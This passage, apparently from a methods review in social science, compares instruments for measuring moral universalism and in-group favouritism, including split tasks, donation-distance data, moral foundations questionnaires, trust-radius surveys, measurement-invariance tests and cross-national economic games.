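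French data show a similar pattern. In *Universalism Across Private and Collective Allocation Channels*, Athias and Ventelou gave respondents two tasks besides the €40 splits described earlier. In the first, respondents made six choices about how to divide money between themselves and a random person, which researchers convert into an angle that increases with generosity. The second was a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. The analysis covered 805 French nationals. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on the private split had, on average, an angle about 1 to 2 degrees larger, on a scale from about −16 to 61 degrees, and contributed more to the pot.

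By contrast, people who wanted the state to split its money more evenly contributed less to the pot, after controlling for their private split. Athias and Ventelou suggest that these people see helping others as the job of public institutions. However, the two splits are closely correlated, and estimates with opposite signs are often unreliable when predictors overlap this much. The negative link was also close to zero when the state money had to pay for healthcare. The result for the private split is more reliable, though it too concerns generosity towards one random person rather than a choice between a compatriot and a foreigner.

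### Real donations at different distances

Enke, Fisman and colleagues (2023), in *Universalism and Political Representation*, looked for universalism in donations that people made with their own money. They used about 3.9 million donations, worth some $305 million, from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask for money for classroom projects. For every congressional district, they estimated how quickly donations fell with distance:

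log donations from district i to district j = θᵢ × log distance + level for i + level for j

The two levels account for some districts giving more overall and others receiving more. θᵢ is the slope for the donor district. If it is −1, donations halve when the distance doubles, and if it is −0.5, they fall by only about 29 percent. A flatter slope means a more universalist district. Like the split task, this approach measures where people give, not how much.

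People may donate to distant places because they have friends there. The researchers therefore estimated a second slope, measuring the distance between two districts by how rare Facebook friendships between them are. The two slopes correlated at 0.73, and the researchers averaged them. To check whether parents were just funding their own children's classrooms, they also excluded all donations within the donor's state, and the results were very similar.

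District universalism correlated at 0.50 with the Democratic vote share in House elections, compared with 0.05 for household income and 0.14 for the share of college graduates. In their speeches in Congress, representatives of more universalist districts also used more language about care and fairness, relative to loyalty and authority, even when compared with members of their own party. When the researchers used only donations made before the election of the later Congress, some of these links were no longer significant in the strictest comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the smaller sample.

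This is good evidence that favouritism towards the near and familiar varies from place to place and persists over time. Slopes from earlier and later donations correlated at 0.84, much higher than the week-to-week figure for individuals, although averaging over thousands of donors removes most personal fluctuation. But nobody in the study answered a split question, so the study supports the concept more than it supports using splits to measure it. The closest to a direct comparison is a correlation of 0.47 with an earlier measure based on a moral questionnaire. A flat slope could also come from a mixture of donors who give only locally and donors who give only far away. And because donors chose to use the website, Enke and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it attracted mainly universalists in Democratic districts and mainly locally minded people in Republican ones, which would make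 the link with voting misleading.

### Splitting evenly to look good

Someone who wants to seem fair-minded may give a stranger half the money without caring much about strangers. Raux (2022), in *Moral universalism as a signal*, registered an online experiment to test this. Participants in the US split $1 between another participant in the US and one living abroad, then played a prisoner's dilemma with a partner. The partner learned how they had split the dollar in the public version but not in the private one. The partner was also either American or foreign, so there were four conditions. In total, 889 people made the splits.

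Raux predicted that people would give more to the foreigner when the partner could see the split, and more still when that partner was a foreigner. The reasoning is that a partner who expects fair treatment is more likely to cooperate. An American partner might be just as reassured by favouritism towards Americans, so the effect of an American audience is harder to predict. According to the registry entry, data collection finished in June 2022, but the entry contains no results. The claim in its abstract that universalism responds to the audience is not a finding, because it was in the registration before data collection ended.

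More people failed the comprehension questions in the public conditions, and Raux recruited extra participants to replace them. If those who failed would have split the money differently, the public and private groups are no longer fully comparable, which matters for anyone repeating the design. With these sample sizes, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations between public and private splits, and about 0.26 between the two public conditions.

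Even a clear effect would not show that ordinary survey answers are signals. Survey respondents have no partner to impress, and their gifts are anonymous. Most respondents also favoured their own groups, giving them about 62 of every 100 dollars or trust points on average. This would be odd if they were mainly trying to appear impartial, though some may have been trying to appear loyal.

The experiment with paid choices doesn't resolve the worry, because in a bystander version being generous to a stranger costs the person nothing, even when the money is real. The DonorsChoose data are more useful here, since those donors gave up their own money. They may still have cared about their reputation, but they could have improved it for less money than by donating to a distant school.

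If everyone feels the same pressure to look universalist, average scores rise but the ranking of respondents stays the same. The ranking becomes less accurate when the pressure is stronger in some groups than in others. Athias and Ventelou cite research by Leonardo Bursztyn and co-workers which found that bias towards one's own group can stay hidden while universalist norms are strong and emerge when those norms weaken, as they did after Donald Trump's election victory. If universalism is more admired on the left, part of the gap between left and right could be a difference in what people are willing to admit. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people on each side to make their splits in public or in private. If an audience changed answers much more on the left than on the right, the gap in an ordinary survey would be suspect.

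## Questionnaires on moral values, trust and moral concern

A split shows whom someone favours, but not how much they care about others overall or which moral principles lie behind the choice. Questionnaires can measure both, since respondents rate each principle or group separately. The drawback is that respondents can rate both loyalty and impartiality as extremely important without ever having to choose between them.

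### Rating moral principles

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) measures the five moral "foundations" described earlier. It has 30 scored questions and two that catch inattentive respondents, one of which is whether being good at maths matters to right and wrong. In the first half, people rate from 0 to 5 how relevant certain considerations are to their moral judgments, such as whether someone was cruel or betrayed their group. In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements, such as that people should stay loyal to relatives who have done something wrong. Each foundation has six questions, so its score can range from 0 to 30.

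In *Moral Values and Voting*, Enke (2020) reduces these totals to a single index of how much weight someone gives to universalist values relative to communal ones. The index adds the totals for harm and fairness, subtracts those for loyalty and authority, and leaves out purity. Suppose Ruth, who values a friend's gain three times as much as a stranger's, answers as follows.

| Foundation | One of the six questions, in paraphrase | Ruth's answers | Total |
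|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Did someone look after a weak or vulnerable person? | 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 2 | 25 |
| Fairness | Was someone denied their rights? | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 20 |
| Loyalty | Did someone betray their group? | 3, 5, 5, 3, 5, 3 | 24 |
| Authority | Did someone fail to respect authority? | 3, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 15 |

Her index is (25 + 20) − (24 + 15) = 6, on a scale from −60 to 60. The scoring sheet gives the averages for politically moderate Americans as 20.2, 20.5, 16.0 and 16.5, which makes their index 8.2, so Ruth is slightly more communal than they are. But she takes both kinds of value more seriously than the average moderate does, with a universalist total of 45 against 40.7 and a communal total of 39 against 32.5. Neither a split nor the index can show this, so researchers should report the two totals alongside the difference.

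They should also check the sign of the score, because *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (Enke, 2019) uses the same 24 questions but subtracts the universalist answers from the communal ones, so Ruth would score −6.

Enke identified the contrast between two groups of the four foundations through a principal component analysis of a nationally representative American survey. This method finds the combinations of answers along which people differ most. The index also predicted whether people gave money and time to nationwide charities rather than to their local communities, and it was at most weakly related to income, education and altruism. These results make the index a reasonable summary of how Americans differ in their values.

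It is less clear that the index measures favouritism. The harm questions are about whether somebody suffered, not who it was, and some of the communal questions have little to do with in-groups. Agreeing that men and women have different roles in society raises the authority score, and objecting to inherited wealth raises the fairness score. Left and right disagree about both statements, so part of any link between the index and voting may come from the wording of the questions. When Enke analysed universalist and communal values separately in his survey of about 4,000 people, support for Donald Trump fell with universalist values and rose with communal ones. The link therefore doesn't come from one half of the index alone, but the political content of the questions could affect both halves.

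Abstract questions may also exaggerate how much people disagree. When researchers in Britain and the United States asked people to compare concrete moral violations, those at opposite political extremes ranked them in a similar order. They agreed much less when comparing the questionnaire's general considerations.

Most of the available answers come from volunteers. Between 2008 and 2018, 338,875 people completed the questionnaire on YourMorals.org. Enke finds that American respondents became considerably less universalist over that decade, but this could partly reflect changes in who visited the site. For international comparisons, *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* relies mainly on 28,432 immigrants, comparing people who live in the same country but were born in different ones. This avoids comparing one country's volunteers with another's, though the immigrants also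 volunteered.

### The 2023 revision

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, rebuilt the questionnaire with data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study.) They started with 116 statements and kept 36, six for each of six foundations. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them, and a foundation's score is the average of its six ratings. They dropped the questions about relevance because these had made the answers less consistent and confused some researchers.

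The revision splits fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality. Equality includes the view that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, and proportionality includes the view that people who work harder should end up with more money. The two are not opposites, since their correlation averaged 0.21 across 19 countries, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

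Enke's index therefore has no automatic equivalent in the new version, and the same person can score as communal or universalist depending on whether the researcher replaces fairness with equality or proportionality. For example, a respondent might average 4 on care, 2 on equality, 5 on proportionality, 4 on loyalty and 3 on authority. If equality replaces fairness, the universalist average is 3, the communal average is 3.5, and the index is −0.5. If proportionality replaces it, the universalist average is 4.5 and the index is +1.

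Either choice can be defended. Equal shares for everyone resemble the even split that scores 50, but rewarding people by merit, whoever they are, is universalist in Parsons and Shils's sense. Neither foundation measures whether people think friends and strangers should get the same treatment. A researcher who wants a single index should choose the formula before seeing the data and show how the results change under the alternative.

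### Trust in near and distant people

Surveys have long measured trust by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. The answer depends on whom the respondent pictures as "most people". A villager thinking of the village and a city dweller thinking of passers-by may both answer that most people can be trusted, but mean different things. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, call this the radius problem.

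The World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries, now also asks about six specific groups. Respondents say whether they trust each one completely, somewhat, not very much or not at all. Delhey and colleagues proposed treating family, neighbours and people one knows as the in-group, and people met for the first time, people of another religion and people of another nationality as the out-group. The simplest index of the radius of trust is the gap:

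trust gap = average in-group trust − average out-group trust

Answers score from 4 for "completely" down to 1 for "not at all". If Ruth gives 4, 3 and 3 to the in-groups and 2, 2 and 1 to the out-groups, her averages are 3.33 and 1.67, and her gap is the first minus the second, 1.67. A larger gap means a narrower radius. Cappelen and colleagues subtract the in-group average from the out-group average, so in their work a higher number means a broader radius. They find a broader radius in countries with higher universalism scores.

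The trust questions cover beliefs about other people, which a money split doesn't measure. Unlike the trust points in the split surveys, they also record how much someone trusts each group. The gap in trust between groups doesn't show this level, because it is 0 both for someone who trusts all six groups completely and for someone who trusts none of them. Van Hoorn (2015), in *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius*, therefore treats the level of trust and its radius as separate quantities.

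The scale also has an upper limit, so people who already trust their family completely cannot report trusting them more. Where nearly everyone does, differences in the gap between in-group and out-group trust will come mostly from out-group trust, and a researcher may learn as much from its average alone.

Delhey and colleagues estimated the radius from how answers to the old question related to in-group and out-group trust within each of 51 countries, rather than from this gap. If the people in a country who say "most people can be trusted" stand out mainly for trusting foreigners and new acquaintances, "most people" has a wide meaning there. In 41 of the countries, it referred mainly to out-groups. The radius was narrower in Confucian countries and wider in rich ones, and some countries' trust rankings changed greatly once the researchers took it into account. Because this method gives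 only one figure per country, two of the three researchers later suggested using out-group trust instead in studies of individuals.

### How far moral concern extends

Splits and trust questions cover only human beings. The Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Charlie Crimston and other psychologists introduced in 2016, also covers animals, plants and places such as a rainforest. Respondents place 30 entities in one of four zones: an inner circle of moral concern, an outer circle, the fringes, or outside the moral boundary. The human entities include relatives, compatriots, foreigners and criminals. An entity in the inner circle counts 3 points and one outside the boundary counts 0, so the total ranges from 0 to 90.

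The total score mixes how much people care with how evenly they care. Someone who puts all 30 entities on the fringes scores 30, and so does someone who puts ten in the inner circle and the other twenty outside. Yet the first person rates every entity equally, while the second separates the ten from the rest as sharply as the scale allows. To study moral universalism, a researcher could subtract the average rating of human out-groups from the average rating of family and other in-groups. This would also leave out concern for nature, which the total combines with concern for strangers.

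In 2019, Adam Waytz and colleagues asked Americans to divide 100 "moral units" among 16 groups, ranging from immediate family through all people on all continents to animals, plants and everything in existence. More liberal respondents gave a larger share to non-humans. As when people split a sum of money, the answers show how they divide their concern but not how much they have in total.

The article became famous for a different question, in which respondents clicked on one of a set of nested rings to mark how far their moral circle reached. A click on an outer ring included everyone inside it, family among them. The article displayed the clicks as heat maps, in which conservatives' clicks clustered near the centre and liberals' further out. Many people on social media misread the maps as proof that liberals care more about strangers, or even rocks, than about their own families.

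The division of units does involve a trade-off, but it is hard to interpret because the groups differ so much in size. Suppose a respondent gives 10 units to five close relatives and 60 to all the people on all continents. The larger share goes to strangers, but each relative gets 2 units, more than 250 million times as much as each of the world's eight billion people. The answers don't show whether respondents were thinking about whole groups or individuals. A split between one friend and one stranger avoids this problem.

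### A friend against a rule

The passenger's dilemma is older than all of these instruments. In 1951 the sociologists Samuel Stouffer and Jackson Toby asked students to imagine riding in a car driven by a close friend, who is speeding and hits a pedestrian. There are no other witnesses, and the friend's lawyer says that testifying that the friend was driving within the speed limit may save him from serious consequences. The students were asked how much right the friend has to expect this testimony and whether they would give it. Stouffer and Toby combined these answers with answers to three similar dilemmas to place people on a range from universalism to particularism, as Parsons and Shils used the terms.

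Fons Trompenaars, a Dutch management consultant, later asked managers around the world whether they would lie for the friend in the car story. More than 90 percent in Switzerland and the United States said they would not, compared with about a third in Venezuela.

Unlike money splits, the story includes a general rule that forbids helping the friend, and following that rule may send the friend to prison. But people's answers depend on more than loyalty. Some people will refuse to lie because they fear a perjury charge or believe that lying under oath is a sin. Others will lie because they expect the police and courts to treat their friend unjustly, and in a country with corrupt courts they may be right. The pedestrian is the only stranger in the story, and a respondent can tell the truth without considering the pedestrian at all. The dilemma is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of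 altruism towards strangers, though it is a good measure of whether people put rules above friendship.

### Schwartz's "universalism" value

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz uses the word "universalism" for one of the ten basic values in his theory, defined as understanding, tolerance and protection for the welfare of all people and of nature. In one of his questionnaires, respondents read short portraits of people and say how much each person resembles them. A typical universalism portrait describes someone who wants everyone in the world to have equal treatment and equal opportunities. Researchers average the answers to the universalism portraits and subtract the respondent's average across all the portraits, so a high score means universalism matters more to the respondent than most other values do.

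Schwartz's universalism and moral universalism involve different trade-offs. When people split money between a friend and a stranger, any money for the stranger comes at the friend's expense. In Schwartz's theory, universalism conflicts mainly with power and achievement, which concern a person's own status and success. Concern for friends and family is a separate value, benevolence, which sits next to universalism and tends to go with it. A person devoted to both friends and humanity would score high on Schwartz's universalism and might still give a friend $750 of the $1,000. Caring for nature also raises the Schwartz score, though it has no bearing on how someone treats strangers.

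Reviews that pool studies of "universalism" should keep the two separate. A researcher who has only Schwartz's questions could subtract universalism from benevolence to get closer to the contrast between near and distant people, but would still need to leave out the environmental questions.

### Does a question mean the same thing in two cultures?

Before comparing countries on any of these scores, a researcher needs to know whether a question works in the same way in each. This property is called measurement invariance. The usual tests assume that

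answer = starting level + loading × trait + error

where the trait is what the researcher wants to measure, the loading is how strongly the answer responds to it, and the starting level is the answer someone would give if the trait were zero. Imagine two countries whose people are equally loyal, with a trait of 2 and a loading of 1. In one country the starting level of a question about patriotism is 1. In the other it is 2, because schools have taught everyone to say yes to such statements. The average answers are 3 and 4, and a careless researcher will report a difference in loyalty that does not exist.

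| Level of invariance | What has to match across countries | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which trait | Saying that the same traits exist in each country |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing how the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | The starting levels as well | Comparing country averages |

If people in one country agree more readily with everything, both halves of Enke's index rise by similar amounts and the difference between them barely changes. The same is true of the trust gap. But if only the answers to the loyalty questions shift, as in the patriotism example, subtraction does not cancel the error.

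The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a poor record on these tests. Atari and colleagues review several, including one of a 20-question version among students in 27 countries that did not find the invariance needed for comparisons. In each of the first nine countries, the standard model estimated a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible and suggests that respondents did not separate the foundations as the theory does. By contrast, Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures*, found support for the five foundations in 30 societies. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Doğruyol and colleagues compared two large blocks of countries, which can hide failures in individual countries, and also found that loadings differed between the blocks.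 Neither study gives good grounds for ranking countries by their average scores.

Part of the trouble comes from the questionnaire's format. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 464,229 people and found that the model fitted far better once it allowed for the two kinds of question, relevance and agreement. Answers to the same kind of question evidently correlate partly because they share a format.

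Enke's index requires only that the foundations divide into two groups, not that all five be distinct. In the United States, answers do divide this way, with care and fairness in one group and loyalty, authority and purity in the other. In Iran, as Atari and colleagues report from earlier work, the foundations were much more densely connected, and the original questionnaire failed all three levels of invariance in a comparison with the United States. A difference between the two groups means little where respondents do not separate them, so the index is safest to use within countries where the division has been found.

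The revised questionnaire does better. Atari and colleagues tested it on about 205 people in each of 19 countries and accepted a foundation if no more than 25 percent of its loadings and starting levels differed across countries.

| Foundation | Starting levels that differed |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

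Only purity failed the test, and the loadings matched for all the other foundations. But loyalty, the core of communal values, barely passed. Across six questions in 19 countries, 28 of its 114 starting levels differed, and one more would have put it over the limit. The 19 countries did not include the United States, China, India or Iran, whose respondents had earlier helped the researchers choose the questions. Researchers who want to compare average loyalty in countries such as China and the United States should run the test again.

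Evidence on the other instruments is more uneven. The standard trust question lacks invariance because "most people" refers to a narrower circle in Confucian countries. Asking about six named groups reduces the problem, though Nigerians may have neighbours "of another religion" while Moroccans may rarely meet such people. For Schwartz's values, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz tested a 21-question version in 20 European countries. The loadings matched well enough to compare relationships, but the intercepts did not match well enough to compare averages across all 20 countries. The researchers also had to merge universalism with benevolence because the answers did not separate them, which is a problem for any measure that subtracts one from the other.

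The passenger's dilemma can't be tested this way on its own, because a single question gives no pattern to compare, but Stouffer and Toby's full set of four could be. Some entities on the Moral Expansiveness Scale mean different things in different cultures. Cows are livestock to a farmer in Iowa but sacred to many Hindus, so a high rating for cows doesn't necessarily show that someone's moral concern is unusually broad.

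### Choosing an instrument

None of these questionnaires can replace a split, because none makes people choose between one friend and one stranger, but they are most useful alongside one. For example, someone whose universalism score has risen may have come to trust strangers more or friends less, and a researcher can use the six trust questions to find out which. The last column of the table lists what researchers should report with each score so that readers don't misinterpret it.

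| Question | Instrument | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person favour a group member over a stranger when they can keep nothing? | Bystander version of a split task | A separate measure of overall altruism |
| Which moral principles matter to this person? | Revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire | All six scores, with a new invariance test for countries outside the original 19 |
| Do communal principles outweigh universalist ones, in a form comparable with earlier American studies? | Original questionnaire with Enke's index | The universalist and communal totals |
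| How far does trust extend beyond people one knows? | World Values Survey trust questions | Average out-group trust, and the direction of subtraction |
| Does moral concern reach outsiders, wrongdoers and animals? | Moral Expansiveness Scale | Separate averages for in-groups, human out-groups and non-humans |
| How do people divide a fixed amount of concern among ever wider groups? | The 100 moral units | Whether respondents were told to think of groups or individuals |
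| Will someone break a rule for a friend? | Passenger's dilemma, preferably all four stories | Trust in the courts |
| Does the welfare of all people and nature matter more to someone than their own status? | Schwartz's universalism value | Benevolence, and the results without the environmental questions |

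## Games in which favouring one's group costs the player something

A survey respondent can give a friend $800 of an imaginary $1,000, or rate loyalty as highly important, without losing any money. Sceptics of such answers often treat two complaints as one, that the money is imaginary and that the respondent gives up nothing, although either can be true without the other.

| | The decision-maker can keep nothing | The decision-maker can keep some |
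|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money | Imagine splitting $100 between a cousin and a stranger | Imagine having $100, and say how much you would give a cousin, then how much you would give a stranger |
| Real money | Split a real $100 between a cousin and a stranger | Receive a real $100 and decide how much to give a cousin or a stranger |

The workers in Enke and colleagues' paid splits divided real money, but favouring their own group cost them nothing because they could keep none of it. Players in a hypothetical dictator game also lose nothing, because the money they are asked to give up is imaginary.

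### Whether real money changes favouritism

The meta-analysis *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) found that people accept a personal cost more readily for members of their own group than for outsiders, and that the difference is small to medium. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the meta-analysis covered 212 experiments and found as much favouritism with real money as with hypothetical money. It puts the difference at 0.27 standard deviations when the same people dealt with both kinds of partner. By the usual convention in psychology, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

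Cappelen and colleagues cite this result in defence of their hypothetical splits. It suggests that imaginary money is less of a problem than sceptics fear, but the experiments concerned cooperation, where helping a partner lowers the player's own payoff. They don't show whether people who favour a friend at no cost to themselves would also do so at their own expense. The result also concerns average favouritism, which could be the same with real and imaginary money even if different people showed it. It is therefore weaker evidence about ranking individuals than Enke and colleagues' experiment, in which the same workers made both kinds of choice.

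Paid and unpaid experiments may differ in ways other than payment. Romano and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 2,400 people in Brazil, India and Poland to play for real or hypothetical money. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they gave or how much they favoured compatriots. The estimated effect of payment on favouritism was 0.01, compared with an average favouritism of 0.29 across all the nations in the study. However, Brazilians and Poles showed only about half the usual favouritism, so there was less of it for payment to change.

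### A prisoner's dilemma in 42 nations

That test was part of a much larger experiment, which Romano and colleagues ran online in December 2018 with 18,411 people from 42 nations. Each player started with 10 units and decided how many to give to a partner, who received double the amount. The partner had the same choice. If both players kept everything, they ended with 10 units each, and if both gave everything, they ended with 20 each. If one kept everything and the other gave everything, the first ended with 30 and the second with nothing. A unit stood for 2.5 minutes' pay at the average wage in the player's country, but only players in Brazil, India and Poland received any money.

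Participants each made 12 decisions, always with a new partner, and never learned what the partners did. Four partners were compatriots, four came from other nations, and four had no stated nationality. The measure of national favouritism was the difference between what participants gave compatriots and what they gave everyone else.

As in the dictator game, this difference depends on how much people care about others overall, as well as on how evenly they spread that care. Each unit given costs the giver one and brings the partner two. If each extra unit of money is worth as much as the last, a player should give everything to anyone whose altruism weight is above 0.5 and nothing to anyone whose weight is below it. Ruth, with weights of 0.9 for a friend and 0.3 for a stranger, would give the friend all 10 units and the stranger none, while Paul, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, would give neither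 anything. Real players were less extreme and gave about 41 percent of their units on average.

People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. Romano and colleagues also compared giving to foreigners with giving to partners of unstated nationality, and concluded that people were trying to favour compatriots, not to disadvantage foreigners. They acknowledge that the game is a poor test of hostility, because players can withhold a gift but cannot harm anyone.

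### How much the nations differed

Romano and colleagues describe national favouritism as varying very little around the world, which is right relative to the differences between individuals. The standard deviation of favouritism was 0.13 between nations and 1.25 within them, so nationality accounts for only about 1 percent of the total variation. Some of the variation within nations is probably noise, because each person made only 12 decisions, but even without that noise, nationality would be a very weak predictor of how much someone favours compatriots.

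National favouritism is very widespread, but its strength varies between nations. Estimates range from 0.05 standard deviations in Peru and 0.06 in Hong Kong and Nigeria to 0.40 in Canada and 0.44 in Venezuela. Chance explains part of this range. If the estimates behave like ordinary paired comparisons, samples of about 400 people would give them a standard deviation of about 0.05 even if every nation were the same. The actual standard deviation is about 0.09, which implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of around 0.08, or roughly a third of the average effect.

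None of the characteristics that the researchers tested explained the differences. Favouritism was unrelated to the rule of law, government effectiveness, religiosity, church attendance, the historical burden of disease, how easily people form new relationships, the strength of kinship norms, or the influence of the medieval Western church. Culturally distant nations differed in favouritism no more than culturally similar ones. With only 42 nations, a study will usually miss a true correlation below about 0.4, so these results count against strong links but do not rule out moderate ones.

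The overall level of giving did vary between nations, from 34 percent of the units in Japan to 49 percent in Bolivia. It was higher in nations with more individualist values, less infectious disease in the past and more fluid social relations. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they tested many characteristics, so the individual links need confirming. But the results do show that the experiment could detect differences between nations. If the researchers had looked only at giving to foreigners, they might have mistaken these differences in generosity for differences in universalism.

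### Caring about compatriots or trusting them

People may give more to their own group because they care about it more, or because they expect its members to give more in return. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of economic games, concludes that how much each contributes is still unclear. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, someone who dislikes being taken advantage of may cooperate less with a foreigner without caring any less about them. A version in which the recipients are bystanders largely avoids this problem because they do nothing in return.

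The meta-analysis provides some evidence that expectations contribute to favouritism. Favouritism was stronger when both players knew that they shared a group than when only one did. If only one player knows, that player may still feel loyal to the partner but has no reason to expect special treatment in return. In the 42-nation experiment, people also expected compatriots to give more, and those expectations were associated with greater favouritism. But Romano and colleagues asked about expectations after each decision, so some players may have adjusted their answers to justify their choices.

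Concern for reputation explains less of this favouritism. In half of the decisions, players knew that the researchers would publish their choices online under a pseudonym. People gave slightly more in these rounds, but favoured compatriots just as much as in private. But a pseudonym of two letters and two numbers gives a player very little reputation to protect, so players might still favour compatriots more or less if their neighbours were watching.

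### The random allocation game

In many societies, favouring one's group means bending a rule, as when an official moves a cousin up the queue. The random allocation game tests this. Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project*, describe the following procedure:

1. The player sits alone with 30 coins, a die with two colours and two cups, each for a different recipient.
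2. The player silently chooses a cup and rolls the die.
3. If one colour comes up, the coin must go into the chosen cup. If the other colour comes up, it must go into the other cup.
4. The player repeats this for all 30 coins.
5. The researchers count the coins and pass them on to the recipients.

Nobody can catch a cheat, because nobody else knows which cup the player had in mind. Even a hidden camera would not help. But if everyone follows the die, each cup should receive half of the coins on average, so the researchers look for a departure from half. For an honest player:

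expected coins in a cup = 30 × 0.5 = 15

standard deviation = √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.7

About 96 percent of honest players will therefore put between 10 and 20 coins in a given cup. Suppose a player ignores the die for one coin in five and puts that coin in the cup of someone from their own village. That cup will get 18 coins on average, but about 18 percent of honest players will put 18 or more there by luck, so a total of 18 is not enough to fairly accuse a player of cheating.

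Luck averages out over many players. The table shows how clearly researchers can detect a small bias, in which a distant stranger's cup receives an average of 14.5 coins instead of 15.

| Number of players | Standard error of the average | How many standard errors 14.5 is below 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 3.7 |

The bias is clear with 400 players but could easily be chance with 25. Researchers can then use statistical models to test whether coins are more likely to reach the stranger's cup when the player is from a particular society or holds a particular belief.

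The average does not show how many people cheated. If the favoured cup holds 16 of the 30 coins on average, everyone may have shifted about one coin, or one player in fifteen may have put in all 30 while the rest followed the die. The standard deviation of the totals would stay near 2.7 in the first case but rise to about 4.6 in the second, so researchers should publish the full distribution as well as the average.

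When one of the cups in this game belongs to the player, honesty costs them money. When the cups belong to a neighbour and a distant stranger, the player can't keep any of the money. This is a bystander version with real money, but favouring the neighbour still requires breaking a rule, which makes it closer to the passenger's dilemma than to an ordinary split. A player who cares much more about the neighbour may still follow the die out of honesty, and would then look impartial in the game but not in a survey.

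### Neighbours, distant believers and outsiders

*Impartial Institutions, Pathogen Stress and the Expanding Social Network* (Hruschka et al., 2014) reports results from this kind of game in eight societies. People followed the impartial rule more closely where food supplies were secure and government services were better. The burden of disease did not explain who favoured their own community.

Purzycki and colleagues ran the game with 591 people at eight sites, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Hindu villagers in Mauritius and Buddhists in southern Siberia. The stakes totalled roughly a day's local wage. The Hadza played for maize because cash was more useful to some of them than to others. Each participant played two games, one between themselves and a distant person of their religion, and the other between a local and a distant person of that religion. Those who believed that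 their god knows about and punishes bad behaviour towards others played more fairly towards distant believers.

In *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019) extended the study to 2,228 people, including the original sample. They added recipients from another religion and a dictator game, in which players divided 10 coins between two cups as they liked.

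| The two cups | Can the player gain? | What an uneven result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Player and distant co-religionist | Yes | Selfishness towards someone of the same religion |
| Player and member of another religion | Yes | Selfishness towards an outsider |
| Local and distant co-religionist | No | Favouritism towards the local community |
| Distant co-religionist and member of another religion | No | Favouritism towards the religion |

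Researchers can test whether players favour their own religion at their own expense by comparing what each player gives up for a distant co-religionist with what that player gives up for an outsider. They need both results because a player who keeps everything in both cases is selfish but does not favour either group.

Lang and colleagues again found less local favouritism among people who saw their god as watchful and punishing. In the dictator game, such people also gave more to distant co-religionists. The link between this belief and how people treated other religions varied considerably from site to site. Someone can therefore be impartial between their own village and a distant one while still favouring fellow believers. The researchers deliberately chose outsiders who were not in direct conflict with the players' communities, so the results provide little evidence about favouritism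 between hostile groups.

The fieldwork had problems that are rare in online panels. Two research assistants at one site fabricated data, so Lang and colleagues removed all 72 participants whose games those assistants had run. The researchers also dropped games in which the coins in the two cups did not add up to the number handed out. Because participants play alone, these totals are almost the only check on what happened, and future studies using the game should include independent checks on the staff who record them.

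Other games have shown large differences within a single country, which a national average would hide. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* describes a game in which Afrocolombians and the Emberá, an indigenous people, could take coins from another person for themselves. It was played in two Colombian communities. In the inland community, both groups took more readily from each other than from their own members. On the coast, Afrocolombians were at least as likely to leave coins for the Emberá as for other Afrocolombians. People's own reports of sharing food and money showed a similar contrast. Coastal Afrocolombians commonly shared with the Emberá, while inland Afrocolombians seemed to prefer their own group.

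### Costly games and bystander splits in the same countries

Results from the prisoner's dilemma match those from the Global Universalism Survey for some countries but not others. In the survey, people in China and India gave strangers only about 26 percent of the money, among the lowest shares. China also had one of the highest levels of national favouritism in the prisoner's dilemma, at 0.38 standard deviations, but India's was slightly below average, at 0.20. Cappelen and colleagues found that many populations in sub-Saharan Africa were relatively universalist, and the three countries from that region in the prisoner's dilemma all showed less favouritism than average (0.06 in Nigeria, 0.14 in South Africa and 0.17 in Kenya). Israel and Ethiopia, at opposite ends of the survey's range, did not take part in the game.

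The studies disagree more sharply about kinship. Universalism in the splits was clearly lower in countries with tighter kinship, whereas favouritism in the prisoner's dilemma had no detectable link with it. Both results could be right, because the survey score includes splits that involve relatives, friends and neighbours, while the game measures only favouritism towards compatriots. Tight kinship might well make people favour a cousin over a compatriot without making them favour a compatriot over a foreigner. Within the survey, people's scores for domestic groups and for compatriots against foreigners correlated at only 0.32. The fairest comparison would therefore use only the survey's question about compatriots and foreigners.

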